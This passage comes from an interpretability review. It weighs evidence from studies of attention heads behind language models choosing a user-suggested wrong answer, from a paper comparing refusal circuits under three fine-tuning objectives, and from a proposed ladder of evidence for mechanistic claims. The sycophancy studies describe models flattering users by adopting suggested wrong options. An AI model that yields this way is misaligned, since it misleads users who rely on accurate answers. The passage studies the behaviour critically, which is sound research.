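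The proposed mechanism has "reader" heads that attend to the letter of the suggested option and "writer" heads that influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues tested the path between them only in Gemma-2-2b, and the test doesn't single out the readers, because the writers evidently pass on the effects of many heads. Resetting three readers undid 17 of 76 switched answers, but only one with the writers held at their original values, which suggests a path from readers to writers. Resetting three random heads from the same layers also undid ten, but only three with the writers held fixed.

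#### Did training change these heads?

The heads could cause the behaviour without causing the difference between two models. To test this, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the readers and writers into a fine-tuned model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The fine-tuned model then chose the suggested wrong option on 81 to 82 per cent of prompts, compared with 80 per cent before. To check that copying weights can change the behaviour, they copied the fine-tuned model's first twelve layers into the base model, and the rate rose from 21 to 90 per cent. The readers' and writers' query and output weights therefore don't explain what training changed, even though the base model already has these heads and uses them.

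They also compared checkpoints of the same model from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The later checkpoint usually responded more strongly to hints. They split the prompts by question and ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the readers. In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and in both directions, this moved the response to a user's suggestion 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

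Their first control failed in Tulu. They had decided in advance that the six middle layers must have more than twice the effect of the strongest control set, but random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, moved 63 to 74 per cent of the difference. In a second round they excluded that layer as well, and all 20 new random sets in each model moved less than 30 per cent of the difference in both directions.

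They chose the exclusion after seeing the result, which made the second control easier to pass. The failure is still informative, because the middle layers and the sets with layer 17 each account for well over half of the same difference, which we would expect if a change in the middle layers reaches the answer through layer 17. The reader heads had the most suggestive attention patterns, but changing attention at those heads alone did not move Tulu's behaviour any closer to the other checkpoint, so it would have been a mistake to attribute the difference to them.

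The set of heads also matters much less outside multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote free answers, resetting these heads undid 16 per cent of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7 per cent in Llama. Resetting the best random set in Llama undid 5 per cent.

### Refusal under three training objectives

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) draws broader conclusions from weaker evidence. It compares how models refuse harmful requests after training on example answers, on answers preceded by written reasoning, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Applying these three methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B gives nine fine-tuned models.

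The analysis replaces activations from a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one and measures how much refusal drops, as a fraction of the difference in refusal between the two prompts. It first finds the five layers with the largest effect in each fine-tune, then patches individual heads and MLP blocks in those layers. The table shows the component with the largest effect and how stable the ranking of components was when the prompts were resampled, measured by average rank correlation.

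| Model | Example answers | With reasoning | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | head 25, layer 30 (0.75) | MLP, layer 31 (0.81) | MLP, layer 29 (0.63) |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP, layer 40 (0.45) | MLP, layer 39 (0.93) | MLP, layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP, layer 32 (0.79) | MLP, layer 31 (0.90) | MLP, layer 32 (0.87) |

The paper concludes from such lists that training with reasoning produces a distinct kind of circuit in all three models, uneven and dominated by MLP blocks. But in Qwen, MLP blocks dominate under all three objectives. And after training with reasoning, the strongest MLP block promotes refusal in Llama (+0.90) but suppresses it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36). MLP blocks also have an advantage in the ranking, because each layer has one MLP block but 16 or 32 attention heads.

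The paper calls Gemma's circuits under the other two objectives "redundant" because all the listed components have similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. But if the components backed one another up, replacing one should change very little. Ten effects of at least 0.24 each add up to more than twice the whole gap, so they must overlap, perhaps because the components work in sequence. Only patching the components together could show how they overlap, and the comparison covers only single components.

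The fine-tuned models differ in more than their training objective. After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so the patched components may be preparing a different kind of text. Each combination of model and objective also has only one fine-tune, all with the same seed, so the rankings could change with another seed. Even the same Gemma checkpoint, run twice on 256 harmless prompts, refused each of 18 prompts once and answered it the other time.

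The gradient estimates for several MLP blocks had the opposite sign from the effects measured by exact patching. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* attributes this to training that changed how these blocks affect refusal in a non-linear way. The simpler explanation is that gradient estimates are often wrong for large changes, with or without training.

### Which words the evidence permits

These studies use words such as "circuit" and "mechanism" for findings backed by very different amounts of evidence. A researcher comparing models A and B can decide how strongly to word her claim by which tests the attention heads have passed.

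| Claim about a head or set of heads | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It differs between A and B | a corrected test on independent prompts |
| It contributes to the difference in behaviour | on new prompts, patching it from one model into the other moves the behaviour further than matched random sets do |
| It is necessary | replacing it in A with B's version removes A's behaviour on new prompts, while matched random sets don't and unrelated abilities stay intact |
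| It is the mechanism | the set closes most of the gap in both directions, and separate tests confirm what each part receives, computes and passes on |

A claim about training recipes also needs repeated training runs at every level. "Necessary" always means necessary for a particular behaviour on a particular kind of prompt, and a set of components can be necessary even when no single component in it is.

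By this standard, the average differences found by Minder and colleagues show that the models differ and that one direction contributes to how well they predict the training texts. The 17 medical heads contribute as a set to the difference between one fine-tune and its original. The components in the refusal study contribute to refusal within their own checkpoints, but showing that "each objective installs its own circuit" would require repeating the training and patching components jointly.

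The eight heads in Llama come closest to being necessary, since resetting them undoes nearly all the switched answers in multiple-choice questions. But the test compares prompts with and without a hint inside one model, so it doesn't show what training changed. The six middle layers contribute to the difference between the two checkpoints. Calling them the mechanism would require identifying what changed inside them and showing how that change affects the answer.
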